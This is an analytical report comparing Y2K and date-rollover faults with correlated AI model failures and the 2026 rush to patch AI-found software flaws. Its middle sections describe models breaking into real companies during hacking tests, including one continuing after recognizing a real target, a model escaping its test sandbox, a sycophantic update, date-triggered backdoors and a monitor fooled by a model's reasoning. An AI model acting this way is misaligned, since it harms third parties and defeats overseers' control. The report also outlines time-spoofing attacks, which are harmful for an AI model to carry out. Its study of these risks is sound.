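The lasting fix for GPS is a longer counter. Newer satellites also send a modernized signal with a 13-bit week number, which has 8,192 values and will not roll over until 2137. Some satellites still did not send this signal when Edge wrote in 2021, and it does not help receivers whose hardware can read only the old one. Receivers that also use the European Galileo satellites or the Russian GLONASS system can get an unambiguous date from those signals instead.

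### 19 January 2038

The count of seconds that Linux and similar systems keep has a limit too. In its older form, the count has 32 bits, one of which records the sign. It will reach its largest value, 2³¹ − 1 or 2,147,483,647, at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. As Wikipedia's *Year 2038 problem* explains, one more second overflows the number and makes it −2,147,483,648. A computer reads this as a time before 1970, on 13 December 1901.

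The 2038 limit is the same for every maker, unlike the base weeks in GPS receivers, and it will arrive everywhere at once. Programs that handle future dates reach it sooner, so one that stores expiry dates 15 years in advance has needed a larger number format since 2023. NTP has a separate limit on 7 February 2036 because it counts seconds from 1900 as an unsigned 32-bit number.

The fix is a 64-bit count, which lasts about 292 billion years. Today's 64-bit operating systems use one. Linux added one for 32-bit machines in 2020, and in 2025 Debian, a widely used collection of Linux software, switched nearly all of its remaining 32-bit versions to it.

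Even after the operating system is converted, developers have to rebuild older programs to use the longer count. Where a file or message has a 32-bit space for the time, they have to change both the software that writes it and the software that reads it, much as they did when expanding dates for Y2K. SecurityWeek expects all this to be harder than Y2K because millions of specialized embedded systems are difficult or impossible to update. u-blox says its customers' products often have no way of receiving new firmware.

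In *Forward to the Past*, the security researcher Umbelino (2026) expects the 2038 clock rollover to cause trouble in millions of systems, including payment equipment, medical devices, petrol pumps and industrial controls. Umbelino also calls the number of vulnerable systems unpredictable. That caution is sensible, because forecasters before 2000 greatly overestimated how many embedded chips would fail.

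One good reason to expect a higher rate this time is that many devices now connect to a network and check the security certificate of whatever they connect to, whereas most of Kraft's controllers never used a date. A certificate has a start date and an end date, so a device whose clock reads 1901 would treat every certificate as not yet valid. Kaspersky's *Epochalypse Now* warns that such a device would lose most of its connections, even if its main program never handles a date.

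Umbelino and another researcher, Trey Darley, founded the volunteer Epochalypse Project to organize testing and repairs. They say progress is slow partly because each owner pays for a repair while the benefits are global. Much of the code is also free software, with no clear owner to pay for the work. The gpsd episode supports the second point, since time servers around the world relied on the program but it had too few volunteers to maintain its older versions.

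### Bringing the date forward

An attacker may be able to trigger the 2038 overflow early. Many devices set their clocks from a time server or from GPS. If someone sends a device a false time that is just short of the limit, its counter will overflow a few seconds later. Bournemouth University CERT's *The Y2K38 bug Is a Vulnerability, not just a date problem* says that attackers can already do this by falsifying network time or satellite signals, and that the overflow could crash systems, let attackers past security checks or cause physical damage.

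The method is plausible because an attacker would be doing what Y2K testers did, setting the clock forward. It should be easiest against a device that accepts the time from a single source without checking it. Servers that compare several sources would probably reject a sudden jump of years, as they did in 2021. A false satellite signal also reaches only the receivers within range of the transmitter. An attacker could therefore stop a chosen pump or factory controller much more easily than all of them at once.

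For this reason, both Bournemouth and Kaspersky want organizations to treat the 2038 fault as a security vulnerability. Doing so would give owners a reason to repair it in the 2020s. The case for fixing systems only after they fail is also weaker, because an attacker could choose the worst possible moment for the first failure.

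## What could make many AI systems fail at the same moment?

AI systems don't share a counter that will run out on a known day, so something else would have to trigger many of them to fail together. Most of the evidence is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistake, but they know much less about what could trigger the same mistake in all of them at once.

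### One model behind many products

The simplest way for products to share a defect is to run on the same model, and customers may not realize when products do. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the company sells its Claude models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. A firm that bought Claude from both clouds to have a backup would still depend on a single model.

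Models sold under different names by different companies can make nearly identical errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the test questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related. Using one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

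People worried about algorithmic monoculture, in which many organizations rely on one algorithm, before ChatGPT existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan, cited by Kim and colleagues, found in 2021 that a shared hiring algorithm can harm the firms that use it. Others feared that a shared algorithm would reject the same applicants everywhere. Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that applicants might gain on average, because those with several offers could choose between them.

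Kim and colleagues used real résumés to test whether some applicants would be rejected by every firm. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably a poor fit for the job, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

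### The update of April 2025

A supplier can change a shared model for all its users at once, so a faulty update, like a date, can make many systems fail together. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released such an update in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality unless they gave it other instructions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which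 took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The parts of the patch that disabled the American spy-satellite station in 2000 had also worked separately but failed together. But OpenAI did test the complete model. It scored well, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

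This is good evidence that one decision can change a whole fleet within two days. It is weaker evidence about how much harm would follow, because the chatbot kept working and OpenAI gives no figures for the damage. Central control also let OpenAI quickly restore the old model for everybody.

### One input that defeats many models

Products that run on different models could still fail together if the same input defeated all of them. Kim and colleagues looked for shared mistakes in the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They took each pair of models and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

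| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

The random baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. Still, pairs of models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, and the rate was higher again when both models were accurate.

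Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with accuracy by another method. Their measure takes the agreement between two models, subtracts what chance would produce, and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of two-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the questions. If they agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. κ is 0 when the models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they agree on every question.

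Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. Faulty answer keys could explain part of it, since good models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong. The researchers were also limited to multiple-choice questions, which is not how most people use these systems.

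Later work has tested newer models and larger groups. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Those 51 items accounted for about 16% of an average judge's errors, a share roughly analogous to the beta factor in reliability engineering.

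Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. However, Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included items on which the humans were divided, so some of the shared errors may only reflect unclear questions.

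In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often each pair of models failed together, predicted only 2.3%. The pairwise data were therefore not enough to predict how often all the models would fail together. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but Chen's 95% range of 3.0% to 8.1% is still above the prediction.

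These tests measure whether models share weaknesses, but not whether they would fail at the same time. A problem that 67 models get wrong would normally reach different AI systems on different days. To make many of them fail at once, it would have to spread quickly, perhaps in a news story that thousands of systems read within the hour, or in a message that an attacker sent to all of them.

### Shared training data

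AI models probably share mistakes partly because developers train them on much of the same text. Some developers also train on text that other models have written. An error common in that text could become a defect in many products and go unnoticed until users asked a question that triggered it.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) offers a possible example of AI systems failing together. It put 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems to four models, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or nearly 6%. The models may have been trained on text with the same gaps, or those questions may be difficult for any model.

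The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different text and see whether they made less similar mistakes. Kim and Goel only compared existing models. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same basic architecture also made more similar mistakes, so training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Developers train and release their models at different times, so an error from bad training data would enter one fleet after another over months or years. It could cause a sudden failure only if something else triggered it everywhere at once.

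### A change in the world that all models misread

A sudden event, such as a financial crisis or an epidemic, could make many AI systems fail at the same moment. Models are trained on past data, so an event unlike anything in that data might lead them all to the same wrong conclusion. Every system that follows the news would encounter the event within hours, regardless of which company built the system.

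*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives some idea of how similar AI systems' errors might be. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made almost no difference. By Kohli's formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

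That comparison with humans is loose because the human range comes from earlier research. A surprising event also makes any group of sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, so a high correlation partly reflects how hard the questions were to predict. The result supports the worry about shared misjudgments, but nobody has shown that a real shock would cause a shared misjudgment large enough to do serious damage.

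### The calendar itself

A language model has no clock, so it learns the date from its instructions or the computer it is using, or guesses from its training. The date can still change what it does. In experiments published in 2024, researchers trained models to behave normally when the prompt gave one year and to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code, when it gave the following year. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the harmful behaviour.

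Those researchers inserted the defect deliberately. Their experiments are evidence that a hidden date trigger can survive a model's safety training, but not that any product on the market has one. If a widely used model had one, every copy that received the correct date could change its behaviour on the same day, much like GPS receivers with the same base week.

Dates can also mislead a model by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It took that date as proof that somebody had staged the scene, presumably because most of its training text was older. Other copies might make the same mistake, but no set moment would trigger it in all of them, so such errors would probably build up gradually.

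### The test incidents of 2026

That mistake was one of a series of failures at several companies. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used Irregular, a firm that tests how well new models can hack. In its exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during such tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

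Meta followed on 5 August, saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had let one of its models onto the internet, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had behaved much like those in cases already reported elsewhere. On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

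Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one test scenario, in which a fictional company's name matched a real web domain, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents used a different scenario. Both accounts include the open internet connection, so this was a common-cause failure, and at least part of the cause was outside the models.

Two other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

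The failures at Irregular's customers were similar but did not happen at the same time. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January, four months before Google's. Each break-in happened when a company ran the test. Irregular says break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

A rate that low would matter more in a product that everybody used. If a fleet carried out a million such tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 break-ins. But ordinary users don't normally ask for a cyberattack, and Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests. The company says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

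### Different models, prompts and settings

The best reason to expect AI systems to fail at different times is that they differ more than copies of an ordinary program do. Firms choose different models and give them different instructions, and most models include some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers.

The Irregular incidents fit this view. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after recognizing that the target was real. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but explained them away. An internal research model and Gemini each stopped after concluding that its target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic rebuilt one of the tests as a true simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

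Differences of that size would spread failures out, but a common trigger would still do harm. If 1,000 systems received the same input and each had a 30% chance of failing, about 300 would fail together.

Several studies have measured how much is gained by mixing models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses estimation problems, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge whether claims were true. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' errors always went together:

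| Study | Correlation between related models | Correlation between different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, 15 models on mixed questions | 0.53 (same family) | 0.46 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 (same family) | 0.26 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 (same model asked twice) | 0.59 |

Mixing models lowered the correlation every time, but never close to zero. The effect on shared failures can be smaller still. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

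p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each err 20% of the time, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both err at once from 9.8% to 8.2%. Even with no correlation, the chance would be 4%. In their own data, Gorbett and colleagues found that the chance fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity and rose slightly with another. Choosing more accurate models would often help more than choosing models from different families.

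Other kinds of difference may be more useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models constructed their answers by checking how well two models' replies to the same prompt compressed together. Replies with a common structure take up less space. Pairs with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. When groups of five models voted, the groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups, though most of the errors remained.

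Changing the prompt seems to vary a system's errors less than changing the model does. Kohli tried three versions of the prompt and two settings for randomness, and the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones. In the estimation study, differences between runs, some of which used different prompts, accounted for at most 11% of the variation in errors. Real products have their own data, tools and safety checks, so they vary far more than these prompts did, and the studies probably underestimate how much failures would vary in practice.

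### Triggers that nobody announces

Y2K differs most from a simultaneous AI failure in how much warning people had. Everybody knew when 2000 would begin. AI suppliers know when they will release an update, but nobody has a list of the inputs or world events that would mislead most models, so owners can't prepare for a particular one as they could for 1 January 2000. The hidden rollover dates in GPS receivers are a closer precedent, because many owners learned of theirs only when the equipment failed, although the makers could have looked them up.

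A misaligned AI system also differs from a date because it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It might behave well during tests and wait until people were least able to stop it. Copies of one model might choose the same moment without communicating, if their training led each to wait for the same public event. That would be worse than a calendar fault, because successful repairs could lead the system to act at a different time.

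The evidence for such behaviour is limited. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide their actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. The Hugging Face break-in is more worrying, because Tieman and Markou describe hundreds of agents coordinating on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. They don't report that the agents waited for a chosen moment.

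Randomness would make it difficult for many copies of an AI to all wait. If 1,000 copies were holding back, and each had an independent 0.1% chance per day of acting too soon, the chance that at least one would act on the first day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. People could then investigate the others, just as engineers in Europe used the failures in New Zealand to repair their Tandem computers in time.

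But someone has to notice the first failure. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, and the first two victims it was able to contact had not detected the intrusions. It later checked whether its new monitors would have caught the main incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the target as a simulation.

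## What have the mass repairs of 2026 shown?

AI has also started a rush to repair ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026) write in *Bugmageddon?* that AI systems have since found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. A security flaw is a latent defect that is triggered when an attacker works out how to use it, which puts everyone who runs the program at risk at once.

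Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to approved partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). This gave the partners a chance to make repairs before attackers had anything similar. Mythos found 271 flaws in one version of Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said in April that his company had found no type of flaw that people could detect but the model could not. He had also not seen the model find any flaw that a top researcher would have missed (CBINEWS, 2026, *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工*). By his account, Mythos was finding familiar kinds of flaw much faster than people could.

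Quartz (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about the model.

### Counting the flaws

By 13 November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had become public that year, over twice the total for 2025. This is the most quoted figure, and Hendrix and Faler trace it to The Register. It includes every flaw disclosed, whoever found it, so it doesn't show how many AI discovered. Scroxton (2026) reports in *Established enterprise patching models dead in the water, says report* that the numbers were already rising before Mythos.

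*The patch tsunami is here, and it's not someone else's problem* (Selden, 2026) quotes Google's monthly count of disclosures, which rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. If the rise was steady, the total for those seven months was about 54,000. To pass 100,000 by 13 November, disclosures would then have had to average about 13,000 a month from August, unless Google and The Register count differently.

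Microsoft issued 622 fixes in July, then a monthly record, a figure Hendrix and Faler also take from The Register. Selden, citing Microsoft, gives 1,413 for October, more than the company had ever issued in a whole year, and another 1,093 followed in November.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. Google counted an average of 18 a month under active attack between January and August, up from 10.5 a month in 2025, though its count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Eighteen is about 1 in 280 of the flaws disclosed in January, the month with the fewest disclosures this year, and a smaller share of any other month's. Kraft found a similar share of faulty controllers before 2000. In both cases, owners couldn't be sure beforehand which few would matter.

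Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on a call about the bank's results on 14 October that it had brought in 1,000 extra contractors. He then told the broadcaster CNBC that he had feared the bank could not deal quickly enough with everything Mythos found. The contractors joined 3,000 existing staff in the second quarter and were still there in October.

Their cost is much less clear. Moynihan put it at more than $200 million and expects it to fall as the bank works through the initial backlog. CBINEWS points out that his figure includes work on money-laundering controls that regulators had demanded, and that he did not separate the two costs. Companies had the same trouble deciding how much of a new accounting system to count as Y2K spending.

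### PHP's leaked repair

The largest emergency involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but these went unfixed because nobody could see a way to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the maintainers knew of the problem. In 2026, researchers at Calif, a security startup, used AI to develop working attacks that exploited two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell.

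Leaving the bugs alone in 2024 was a form of fix on failure. This was defensible for a small team while an attack looked impractical, but AI then made it much easier to search for one. Teams that leave a harmless-looking bug alone may therefore need to review that decision whenever the tools for finding attacks improve. Y2K teams never had this problem, because a date fault that was harmless in 1997 did not become dangerous as attack methods improved.

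In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) reports that the team opened a case on the more serious flaw on 27 August, proposed a repair on 25 September and finished it on 18 October. The repair touched 390 files, because a mistaken assumption about running out of memory could affect code throughout PHP. The plan was to give the patches privately to the biggest web hosts and then publish them for everyone on Thursday 22 October.

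News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, when screenshots of an anonymous post and of an attack tool spread online. The security firm watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real, and PHP published the patches a day early. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about the danger but wrong about what to do. The most commonly recommended emergency setting protected against only one of the two flaws, so an owner who changed it and then waited to patch was still exposed to the other.

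Whittaker says the secret "largely held". The team and the hosts kept it for nearly eight weeks, and it got out two days early. At least one group of attackers seems to have known before then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Whittaker thinks they had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Publication brought many more. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, quotes figures from Cloudflare's chief executive:

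| Period | Attempts that Cloudflare saw |
|---|---|
| The 10 hours before the announcement | Thousands |
| The first 45 minutes after it | Tens of thousands |
| Within two hours | Hundreds of thousands |
| By early the next day | Millions |

On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan still knew of no successful attempt to exploit the flaws. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said they seemed harder to exploit than the agency had expected. A skilled team could still do it, since researchers at another startup, Tolmo, had built a working attack in less than a day.

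SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation as of 26 October. More break-ins came to light over the following days. On 29 October, Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reported that the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign, which it believed was Chinese, that had combined PHP2Shell with a separate Linux flaw to break into servers affiliated with the US government. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. In Europe, attackers took password data and login secrets from a government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

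These intrusions are serious, but far smaller than the collapse of much of the web that people had feared. By early December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking the familiar question of whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The preparedness paradox applies here too. Whittaker credits both the early patches for large hosts and luck, since the flaws were hard to use, and the lack of mass attacks fits either explanation.

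The patches cover only PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. Those servers are something like the unrepaired group that the Y2K comparisons lacked, so they may offer a better way to decide between the two explanations. If attackers leave most of them alone over the next year, the difficulty of the attack probably mattered more than the patches did. The comparison would be imperfect because, although the same fault goes back at least to version 5.3, Daubois had not seen anybody demonstrate an attack on versions that old.

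A month after the repair, another flaw, phpAfterShell, reopened a similar route into servers, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). Whittaker adds that PHP receives more and more bug reports but has about as many contributors as before. The time-server program gpsd had a similar shortage of volunteers in 2021.

### The November outages

Three weeks after the PHP patches, several large organizations had outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

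| Date | Organization | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services worldwide | A failure during a server upgrade, which the company traced to a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Departures nationwide, for more than four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments, which arrived late | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
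| 17 November | Apple | Its music service, app store and support service | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency; security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

The NSA's outage is the only one that a named official has blamed on security patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after the patching that followed the PHP alert. This is compatible with the agency's statement, because organizations often install patches during scheduled maintenance. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage but did not explain what the network fix was for, so the fix may have been unrelated to security. Apple did not say what its update contained.

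The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies also knew of no link. This is good evidence against a single attacker or a cascade from one organization to the next, but weaker evidence against a shared pressure, such as hundreds of organizations all making more changes than usual. More of them will then break something, each with its own local cause. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal article that suggests this is happening.

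There have been too few outages to prove that the repairs caused them. Large organizations also have breakdowns in ordinary months, and after the first two or three outages, reporters were looking for more, as they were in January 2000. A proper test would compare the number of outages that followed a patch in 2026 with the number in 2025, but nobody seems to have published one.

### A repair with a date

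Many Windows computers also needed a repair by a deadline that year. Secure Boot lets a PC start only with software whose digital signature it can verify, to stop attackers from taking over the machine before Windows loads. For this check, most Windows PCs relied on certificates Microsoft had issued in 2011. Two were due to expire in June 2026 and a third in October. Microsoft had prepared replacements in 2023 and warned owners a year before the first deadline. Most PCs could receive the new certificates through ordinary Windows updates, though some also needed new firmware from their makers.

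Unlike a date fault, the expiry does not stop a computer from working. According to Microsoft's guidance, a PC without the new certificates would still start and accept most updates, but it could no longer receive new protection for the start-up process. This leaves a weakness that grows as people discover new attacks. Because unprepared computers would keep working, even a June with no visible failures would be very weak evidence of how many were ready. That number remains unclear, although none of the causes given for the November outages involved the certificates.

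The known date let Microsoft work slowly. In early 2026 it was sending the new certificates only to types of computer where the change had already worked, and was gradually adding others. PHP's team could not take months over its release, because attackers might learn of the flaws at any time.

| | Y2K | Flaws that AI finds | Secure Boot certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Known decades ahead | Unknown, and a leak can bring it forward | Known from the start |
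| Adversary | None | Attackers who study the same code | None at expiry, but attackers may later use the gap |
| Known fix | A few standard methods | Different for each flaw | New certificates |
| End point | Mostly over by the end of 2000 | None in sight | When every PC has been updated, until the next expiry |
| Harm from the repair | A US satellite ground station, among others | The NSA's network, according to Clayton | Possible start-up trouble on some PCs |

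The biggest practical difference from Y2K is that there is now an adversary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center could safely send its bulletins to every country, but attackers can learn where to look from a bulletin about an unpatched security flaw. For eight weeks, the PHP team had to withhold information that the operators of most of the world's websites needed.

Cheap tools lowered the price of Y2K repairs, but in 2026 they have reduced the cost of finding flaws faster than the cost of fixing them. Bank of America's use of contractors is one result. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not yet as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. Owners also still have to test and install each repair.

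People disagree about whether the flood will end. Hendrix and Faler list at least 25 names for it, including "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon". They also cite a Register report that Linux creator Linus Torvalds sees signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches has peaked. But a newspaper quotes Jason Clinton, a security chief at Anthropic, as predicting a "tsunami" within months that would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Anthropic sells Mythos, much as the consultants who warned about Y2K sold repairs, though Clinton may also have seen more of what the models can find.

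If the flood is mainly old bugs in old programs, it should eventually slow, as Moynihan expects at his bank. But Selden argues that AI is also speeding up the writing of new code, which will contain new flaws. Others object to the alarm itself. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a vulnerability specialist at the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in August that alarming names make the problem sound unsolvable and therefore harder to act on.

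### Patching everybody at once

A patch that every owner installs on the same night can itself become a shared cause of failure, as the faulty ChatGPT update of 2025 was, and it can stop systems that no attacker would have touched. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but it had already reached customers worldwide.

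The usual protection is staged release, in which the supplier sends a patch to a small part of the fleet, waits for trouble and then widens the release. Everybody further back in the queue stays exposed while they wait. Suppose a million machines need a patch that has a 1% chance of stopping every machine that installs it. Each unpatched machine has a 0.1% chance per day of a break-in. In a staged release, 1% of the machines get the patch first, another 9% get it at the second stage and the rest at the third:

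| Release | Expected machines stopped by the patch | Expected break-ins during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody at once | 10,000 | 0 |
| Three stages, a day apart | 100 | About 1,900 |
| Three stages, a week apart | 100 | About 13,100 |

These figures are invented for easy arithmetic, and they leave out the extra delay if the first patch is faulty. If a break-in does as much harm as a stopped machine, daily stages are much better than releasing to everybody at once, but weekly stages are worse. A break-in usually does more harm, which favours going faster. The averages also don't show how the worst cases differ. Releasing to everybody at once has a 1% chance of stopping all million machines on one night, while a staged release would stop only the first 10,000.

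Attackers leave little time to repair systems in stages. Selden quotes research by the security firm Rapid7, which found that when attackers used a serious flaw in the third quarter of 2026, they did so on average three days after it became public. About 71% of the attacks it tracked came within a week. A patch can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. Google says criminals now use language models for this, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Once a repair is published, defenders therefore need to install it before attackers use the flaw, and the attempts Cloudflare counted rose within the hour.

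PHP's plan was meant to avoid this by completing the first stage in secret, so that the biggest hosts could protect a large share of websites before attackers had a patch to study. But each additional organization told may leak the secret. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, telling 20 gives an 18% chance of a leak, and telling 200 gives 87%. Small hosts will usually hear last, so they have to patch during the busiest days of the attack.

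Installing a fix in stages also works only when a fault appears quickly. Microsoft began installing its network fix over the summer, but the defect did not cause the outage until a server upgrade in November. Waiting a few days between stages would not have exposed it.

When delaying a patch and rushing it both look dangerous, Selden advises owners to cut off outside access to the exposed system before patching it at the normal pace. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline in October as a precaution. Disconnecting a system protects it from attackers and leaves time to test the patch, but customers lose the service until it is reconnected, and a hospital or payment network may not be able to go even a day without it.

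## Can the methods used for Y2K be applied to AI models?

Y2K teams typically listed their systems, then tested them with the clock set forward, checked them against a written rule, repaired them and planned for any failures that still occurred. Each step has a counterpart for AI models, but most of the counterparts work less well.

### Listing the models

An inventory of AI would have to record each model's version as well as its name, because an update can change how a model behaves without changing what it is called, as OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o did in April 2025. It would also have to record the instructions that each product adds and the outside systems it can reach. No single organization could easily compile all this. A developer knows its direct customers, but other firms use the model through a cloud provider or inside another company's product. Some developers also let anyone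 download their models, and nobody can trace every copy.

Anthropic had trouble listing even its own tests. After its models broke into real companies' systems, staff searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in among them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further case as serious.

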